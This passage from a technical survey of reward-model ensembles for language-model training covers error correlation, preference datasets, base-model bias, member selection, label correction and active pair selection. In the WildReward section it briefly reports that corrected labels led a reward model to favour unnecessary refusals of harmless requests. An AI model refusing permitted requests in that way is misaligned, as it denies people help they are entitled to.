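The ORPO mix was best for maths, TuluDPO for following instructions and Code-Preference-Pairs for programming. The same three led on these tasks with a Qwen model instead, so the differences are unlikely to be chance. However, the tests measured policies trained directly on the pairs. A policy can improve at programming by imitating good programs, so a reward model might benefit less from the same data.

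Liu and colleagues trained one reward model on each of 39 open datasets, and another on all of them combined.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best single dataset | Its score | All datasets combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Chat, safety, reasoning | Infinity-Preference | 88.1 | 79.5 |
| RewardBench 2 | Harder choices among several responses | OLMo 2 mixture (1B) | 66.7 | 65.8 |
| PPE Preference | Votes from Chatbot Arena | Arena votes (100k) | 69.4 | 65.5 |
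| PPE Correctness | Answers that can be checked | UltraInteract | 64.4 | 63.3 |
| RMB | Helpfulness and harmlessness | COIG-P | 74.2 | 73.7 |
| RM-Bench | Substance against style | RLHFlow mixture with safety data | 73.5 | 70.2 |
| JudgeBench | Difficult factual and reasoning questions | Tulu 2.5 | 67.9 | 64.0 |

A different dataset won each of the seven benchmarks. The winning scores average 72.0, three points more than the combined data achieved, so pooling the datasets seems to lose some of the useful signal in each. However, 72.0 is too high a target, because the highest of 39 scores is partly due to luck. On RewardBench, for example, the winner was only 0.3 points ahead of the next dataset.

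Several of the 39 datasets also come from the same source. Seven of the twelve with the highest averages are mixtures that the Allen Institute for AI made for its OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 models. The averages of these seven range only from 68.1 to 69.4.

The combined data averaged 68.9, slightly below the best single dataset at 69.4. If the datasets had contained largely separate and compatible information, the combination should have done clearly better. Either redundancy or contradiction between the datasets could explain why it did not. A reward model trained on part of HH-RLHF, covering harmlessness and attempts to provoke bad behaviour, agreed with only 41.9% of the Chatbot Arena votes. That is worse than guessing, so some of the preferences it learned must be the reverse of what Arena users want. Training one reward model on both kinds of data gives it conflicting signals. An ensemble could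 keep them in separate models, but Liu and colleagues did not test an ensemble of the 39 models.

Human labels seem to contain information that AI labels lack. Datasets with several votes per pair, such as MultiPref, record how far people disagree, which a single AI label cannot, although some of that disagreement may be noise. The reward model trained on 100,000 Arena votes was the best at predicting other Arena votes, at 69.4%, but scored only 57.3 on RMB, where GPT-4 supplied the ratings. The model trained on the best OLMo 2 mixture scored 63.1% on Arena votes and 72.4 on RMB. The Arena model's lead on Arena votes is partly due to its training and test votes coming from the same website. Still, two reward models with such different strengths probably make different mistakes, which is what an ensemble needs. But the Arena model averaged only 61.7 over all seven benchmarks, and a member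 that much weaker can make the ensemble's average less accurate.

AI-written text is nevertheless hard to avoid. Liu and colleagues collected 40 million public pairs from more than 40 sources, and over 99% contained prompts or responses written by language models. More than 95% of the pairs were in English, and over 70% involved questions seeking information or help with code. A language model that sorted part of the collection rated only 6.2% of those pairs as highly controversial. Human annotators can judge AI-written answers differently than GPT-4 does, but they cannot compare kinds of answers that no model wrote.

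### What this leaves open about private data

None of these measurements covers the unpublished preference data that large AI companies use to train their models. Tracing provenance and counting repeated prompts require the text, and the size tests and feature analyses also require the labels.

Benchmark scores do not measure how many separate patterns a preference dataset contains. The 20-billion-parameter InternLM2-Reward, trained on 2.4 million private pairs in English and Chinese, averaged 67.1 on the seven benchmarks. The 27-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward, trained on about 80,000 public pairs, averaged 71.2. The two also have different base models, so the gap cannot be attributed to the data alone.

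Private data could be more varied than open data, since a company with millions of users can collect prompts and reactions that no public dataset includes. It could also be more repetitive, if a few hundred annotators follow one set of guidelines and mostly compare responses from successive versions of the same model. A company could check which is true of its own data by running the tests for shared error described earlier.

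## What helps when adding members does not?

When members share most of their errors, a developer needs scores or labels that do not contain those errors. Even a mediocre source of these can help more than many further members. In the earlier example with ρ = 0.4, going from five members to an unlimited number lowered the error variance from 0.52 to 0.40. Adding one scorer to the original five lowers it to 0.39 if that scorer is as accurate as each member and its errors are unrelated to theirs.

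| Option | New information | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different base models | Other pretraining text, but no new preference labels | Extra training runs | Several direct tests on reward models |
| Choosing members | None beyond the labels used for choosing | Thousands of trusted labels | Small gains, for language models that answer questions |
| New people | Judgements from more users | Filtering noisy feedback | One test at equal data size |
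| Corrected labels | Human judgements of existing pairs | Skilled annotators | Large gains for single reward models |
| New comparisons | Judgements of more informative pairs | Many candidate responses per prompt | Gains on some collections of prompts |
| Outside checks | Whether an answer is correct | Available only for some tasks | Little tested alongside ensembles |

Most of the evidence on data options comes from single reward models. It shows whether an option improves a reward model, but not how much that option would lower the error correlation in an ensemble.

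### Different base models

A reward model keeps some of the biases of the language model it started from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, gave ten leading reward models prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and compared how they ranked one-word answers. Models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively high, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The original language models differed in the same way before any reward training.

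To separate the effect of the base model from that of the data, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, with identical settings and the same 77,000 Skywork preference pairs. The gap between the two was widest at the start and stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, more data reduced the final gap. They estimate that it takes about 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the difference.

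More preference data did not always remove the differences between reward models built on different base models. Those built on Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, still differed from those built on Llama and Gemma after training on 100,000 preference pairs. A published pair of Llama and Gemma reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs. However, their training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, and it may have preserved the base model's biases too.

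Using members from separate pretraining runs can keep them from all sharing an error inherited from one base model, which may be why it helped Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles. But it adds no new judgements from the people whose preferences the ensemble should learn. If one member scores freedom higher and another scores love higher, their average is a compromise, and only human labels can show whether people agree with it.

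Even different language models share many errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on rough numerical estimates. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from two different models. Using different models would therefore raise the limit on the effective number of independent answers from 1.1 to only about 1.7. As Kohli found for judges, the errors of models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than those of models from different families.

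A new base model can also simply be better. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained reward models from 40 language models on the same preference data. The best scored 3–14% higher on RewardBench than a Llama 3 model of similar size, the most common choice at the time. Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 were reliable alternatives. But no family is always best. When Liu and colleagues trained on 26 million pairs, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reward model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, while a Qwen 3 model of the same size averaged 79.3.

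Trying many base models is expensive, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning works better when the reward model and the policy share a base model. This may partly be because reward models favour familiar writing styles. In the paper's own tests, sensitivity to such styles accounted for about 1% of the variance in reward ranks on average, but 4–16% for some models.

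### Choosing members from a pool

A developer who already has many candidates can try to pick those that add the most information. Turkmen and colleagues do this with mutual information, which measures in bits how much a set of answers reduces uncertainty about the correct one. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect every candidate's answers to true-or-false questions with known solutions.
2. Choose the candidate whose answers carry the most information about the correct ones.
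3. For each remaining candidate j, calculate Δ = I(Y; Xⱼ | X_S), the information that its answers Xⱼ add about the correct answer Y when the answers X_S of the members already chosen are known.
4. Add the candidate with the largest Δ, and repeat step 3 until the ensemble reaches the size that the budget allows.

Suppose the first member is right 80% of the time, which provides 0.28 bits of information. An exact copy adds nothing, but a weaker member that is right 70% of the time and makes independent errors adds 0.08 bits. A majority vote of the first member and two such weaker members is right 82.6% of the time, compared with 80% for the first member and two copies of it.

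If errors do not depend on whether the correct answer is true or false, the added information splits into three parts:

Δ = I(Y; Xⱼ) − I(Xⱼ; X_S) + I(Eⱼ; E_S),

where E records which answers are wrong. The first part rewards accuracy and the second penalises agreement with the existing members. The third corrects the penalty, which would otherwise be too harsh. In the example, an exact copy would score −0.72 bits without it, instead of zero.

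In one run on the medical questions described earlier, the information method chose GPT-5-chat, GPT-4.1, Qwen 3, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Choosing by accuracy alone gave four OpenAI models in a row. With five members, the error rate was 16.3% for the information method and 17.0% for the five most accurate models. Without the third part of the formula, the method chose weak models, including a Llama model that was right only 66% of the time, and the error rate levelled off at about 17.3%. On a general knowledge test with six members, the error rate was 14.1% with the information method and 14.9% with selection by accuracy.

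These gains are small given how many labels they require. The medical test used about 6,700 labelled statements to estimate the information, and the 0.7-percentage-point improvement amounts to about 12 of the 1,673 test statements. A developer could apply the method to reward models by treating each member's preferred response as its answer, but Turkmen and colleagues did not test this.

Removing a bad member is simpler. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), a study of models that fill in missing parts of images, reports that removing one unreliable member from an ensemble of image reward models improved results, even though the ensemble became less diverse. Reweighting the members is less promising, since no weighting rule clearly beat the plain mean in Afrin and Shihab's audit.

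### New people

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) took their feedback from ordinary chatbot users instead of a small group of annotators. They used a language model to judge how satisfied users were with each response in WildChat, a public collection of conversations, based on the user's next message. For example, a message pointing out an error counted against the response. In a sample of 10,000 messages, about 82% gave no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. After filtering, the dataset contained 186,000 rated responses.

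To test the effect of adding people, the researchers built pairs of equal-sized datasets, one with ten times as many users as the other. At every size they tried, the reward model trained on more users scored higher on RM-Bench, which tests whether a model judges substance over style. This is the most direct evidence that new people add signal that more data from the same people does not. But more users probably also asked more varied questions, so differences in taste may not explain the whole gain.

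Correcting a few labels in a poorly covered area can change a reward model substantially. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 ratings, about 0.3% of the dataset, in which users had complained about a chatbot correctly refusing a harmful request. With the corrections, their 4-billion-parameter reward model scored the proper refusal higher in 90.4% of test pairs, compared with 28.5% without them. However, its accuracy on harmless requests that should be answered fell from 97.0% to 72.0%, so the corrections also made it favor unnecessary refusals more often.

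The larger WildReward model (8 billion parameters) might be a useful ensemble member because its strengths are unusual. It scored 86.0% on RewardBench, below the 94.3% of the 27-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward model. But on the hardest part of RM-Bench, where style favours the worse answer, it scored 69.7% and Skywork-Reward scored 42.1%. Peng and colleagues did not test the two together. They also passed all their ratings through one language model, which could have added errors.

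### Corrected labels

New judgements of old responses can also help. Liu and colleagues built Skywork-Reward-V2 by correcting the labels of existing public pairs in two stages.

In the first stage, human annotators checked labels under a detailed protocol. They had to look up facts with a search engine and have code run. They could consult language models but had to make the final decision themselves. A reward model trained on AI-labelled pairs was then tested on the human-checked ones. For each pair it got wrong, the system retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. Several language models labelled these, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. Eight rounds of this process produced about a million pairs.

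The second stage was automated. If the prediction of the best reward model so far matched a pair's original label, the system could keep the pair without relabelling it. Otherwise, language models judged the pair. A separate reward model trained only on human-checked labels also filtered the pairs. The researchers started with 40 million pairs and kept 26 million.

The 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on these pairs averaged 85.8 on the seven benchmarks. An earlier Skywork model of the same size, built on Llama 3.1 and trained on about 80,000 pairs, averaged 69.1, and the best previous open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, the new data raised the Llama model's accuracy from 49.3% to 86.5%, a gain that adding more members with the same style bias could not have produced.

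Human curation made the largest difference in the first round, raising the average score by 2.3 points. Language models filtering the new pairs without human examples raised it by only 0.1 points. Showing the models similar human-checked pairs improved their filtering by 0.9 points.

How annotators worked also mattered. In a separate test, a reward model's score rose from 71.0 to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses. It reached 72.1 when they also had notes on what a good response required, and 74.2 when they used the full protocol, which included search engines and other tools. Each method used a different set of pairs, and models trained on those sets had differed by up to 0.6 points beforehand, so the smallest gain could be chance, but the largest is too big to be.

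In the second stage, a pair can enter the training data without further checks if the original label and the reward model make the same mistake. Every ensemble member trained on that data may then learn the mistake.

### New comparisons

A fixed number of labels can also go further if the developer chooses better pairs to compare. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, 30 language models from 12 families each answer every prompt. A small ensemble estimates each response's score r and its uncertainty s, and a selection rule picks two responses for a judge to compare. One rule, DeltaUCB, picks the pair with the largest plausible gap in quality, which means maximising

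(r₁ + βs₁) − (r₂ − βs₂),

where β sets how much the uncertainty counts. Another, DRTS, draws a plausible score for every response at random and pairs a response that looks good with one that looks bad.

The table shows results for prompts from UltraFeedback. The first score is for a reward model trained on the chosen pairs, and the second is a policy's average score on four tests after training directly on the same pairs.

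| How the pair is chosen | Reward model (RewardBench 2) | Policy (average of four tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original UltraFeedback pairs | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| At random | 56.8 | 55.2 |
| Greatest uncertainty | 58.7 | 52.2 |
| Always the same small and large Qwen models | 39.0 | 64.3 |
| DRTS | 60.2 | 63.3 |
| DeltaUCB | 62.9 | 62.6 |

The researchers treat differences below 2 points for reward models and 0.8 points for policies as noise. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pair was no better for reward models than choosing at random. DeltaUCB did clearly better than both. Afrin and Shihab note that Gleave and Irving also found, in 2022, that choosing comparisons by ensemble uncertainty was no better than choosing at random. Always comparing the same two Qwen models gave the best policy but by far the worst reward model, so a reward model seems to need more varied comparisons than a policy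 does.

Active selection also saved much less data for reward models than for policies. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 well-chosen pairs beat those trained on 60,000 random ones, but reward models needed about 40,000 actively selected pairs to match training on the full dataset.

On other prompts, reward models sometimes did better when trained on the original pairs than on newly selected pairs for the same prompts. This happened with the Skywork dataset and with Skywork and UltraFeedback combined. The researchers expected this because Skywork's creators had already selected its pairs for reward modelling. A developer with a carefully curated dataset may therefore gain little by replacing its pairs.

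The method needs fewer labels but not less computing power, since many models must answer each prompt. All its labels came from one AI judge, so better pairs reveal more about that judge's preferences but cannot correct its biases.

For ensembles that represent disagreement, the type of comparison also matters. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in a standard statistical model of choice, asking people to pick the best of three options can reveal how their tastes for different options are correlated, while pairwise comparisons cannot. A developer who wants to know whether people who like one kind of answer also like another may therefore need best-of-three choices rather than more pairs.

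### Outside checks

A program that runs code or compares a final answer with the known solution is not influenced by annotators' habits, so a wrong answer fails even if it is confident and well formatted. If the trick in the earlier best-of-K examples produced a wrong answer, an exact check would reject it even though every ensemble member overrated it.

These checks work only when the policy sometimes succeeds. Afrin and Shihab tried one on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, but their small policy solved none of them. Every response received the same result, so the check could not distinguish better responses from worse ones.

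Open-ended answers are harder because much of what people like cannot be expressed as a program or even described in writing. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 42 kinds of real decision, such as which code changes a project accepts and which stories win prizes. For each, it compared predictions from programs, from programs combined with written criteria that a language model applied, and from a model trained directly on people's choices.

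Programs and written criteria together captured at least 85% of the preference that the researchers could model in code, maths, journalism and law, but only 61–85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. Some maths and software tasks also had gaps of more than 25%, because people judge proofs and code changes on more than correctness. The gaps tended to be larger where more people took part in the judgement.

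Spangher and colleagues estimated how much undiscovered criteria could add and tried to remove misleading cues, but they do not claim to have proved that the remaining preference cannot be put into words. Still, a developer who replaces human labels with a checklist risks losing part of what people value. For open-ended answers, the best available outside check is usually fresh labels from people who did not label the training data and have enough time and tools to check the answers. These labels are slow and expensive to collect, and people may still disagree about taste.

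### How to spend a fixed budget

No study has tested a complete procedure for dividing a budget among members, base models and labels, so the one below is an inference from the evidence so far.

1. **Measure the error correlation.** Buy about 300 trusted comparisons, including responses from the current policy, and calculate ρ and each member's accuracy. Kohli's estimates became stable at about that number.
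2. **Check whether more members can help.** Once J exceeds (1 − ρ)/ρ, most of the remaining error is shared. That happens after nine members at ρ = 0.1, but with the second member at ρ = 0.4. Below this point, adding equally accurate members is a reasonable use of money.
3. **Find the source.** Run a smaller version of the experiment described earlier, with one test member from a new base model and another trained on new data from different people.
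4. **Spend on what worked.** If the new base model lowers the correlation, replace some members with models built on it. If the new data do, buy more labels from new people, on varied prompts. In either case, check that the ensemble's accuracy on trusted comparisons also rises, since a weak member can make the average worse.
5. **If neither helps, look outside.** Use exact checks where they exist and carefully researched human labels elsewhere. Also check the trusted labels themselves, using the two-reference method described earlier where possible.
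6. **Repeat after training the policy.** Its new responses may exploit errors that were rare in the old ones.

Suppose a team has four members, each with an error variance of 1, and the correlation between their errors is 0.8. Averaging their scores gives an error variance of 0.85, and a fifth member would lower it only to 0.84. If the test members show that an equally accurate model with a different base has an error correlation of 0.5 with the existing ones, replacing two of the four with such models would lower the variance to 0.70 without adding to the scoring work. If new labels instead halved the variance of the shared error and left the rest unchanged, the total would fall to 0.45. These figures are invented, but they illustrate one reason to consider labels first when the data are the problem. The team pays for a label once and can use it to train every member, whereas each extra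 member has to score every response for as long as the team uses the ensemble.
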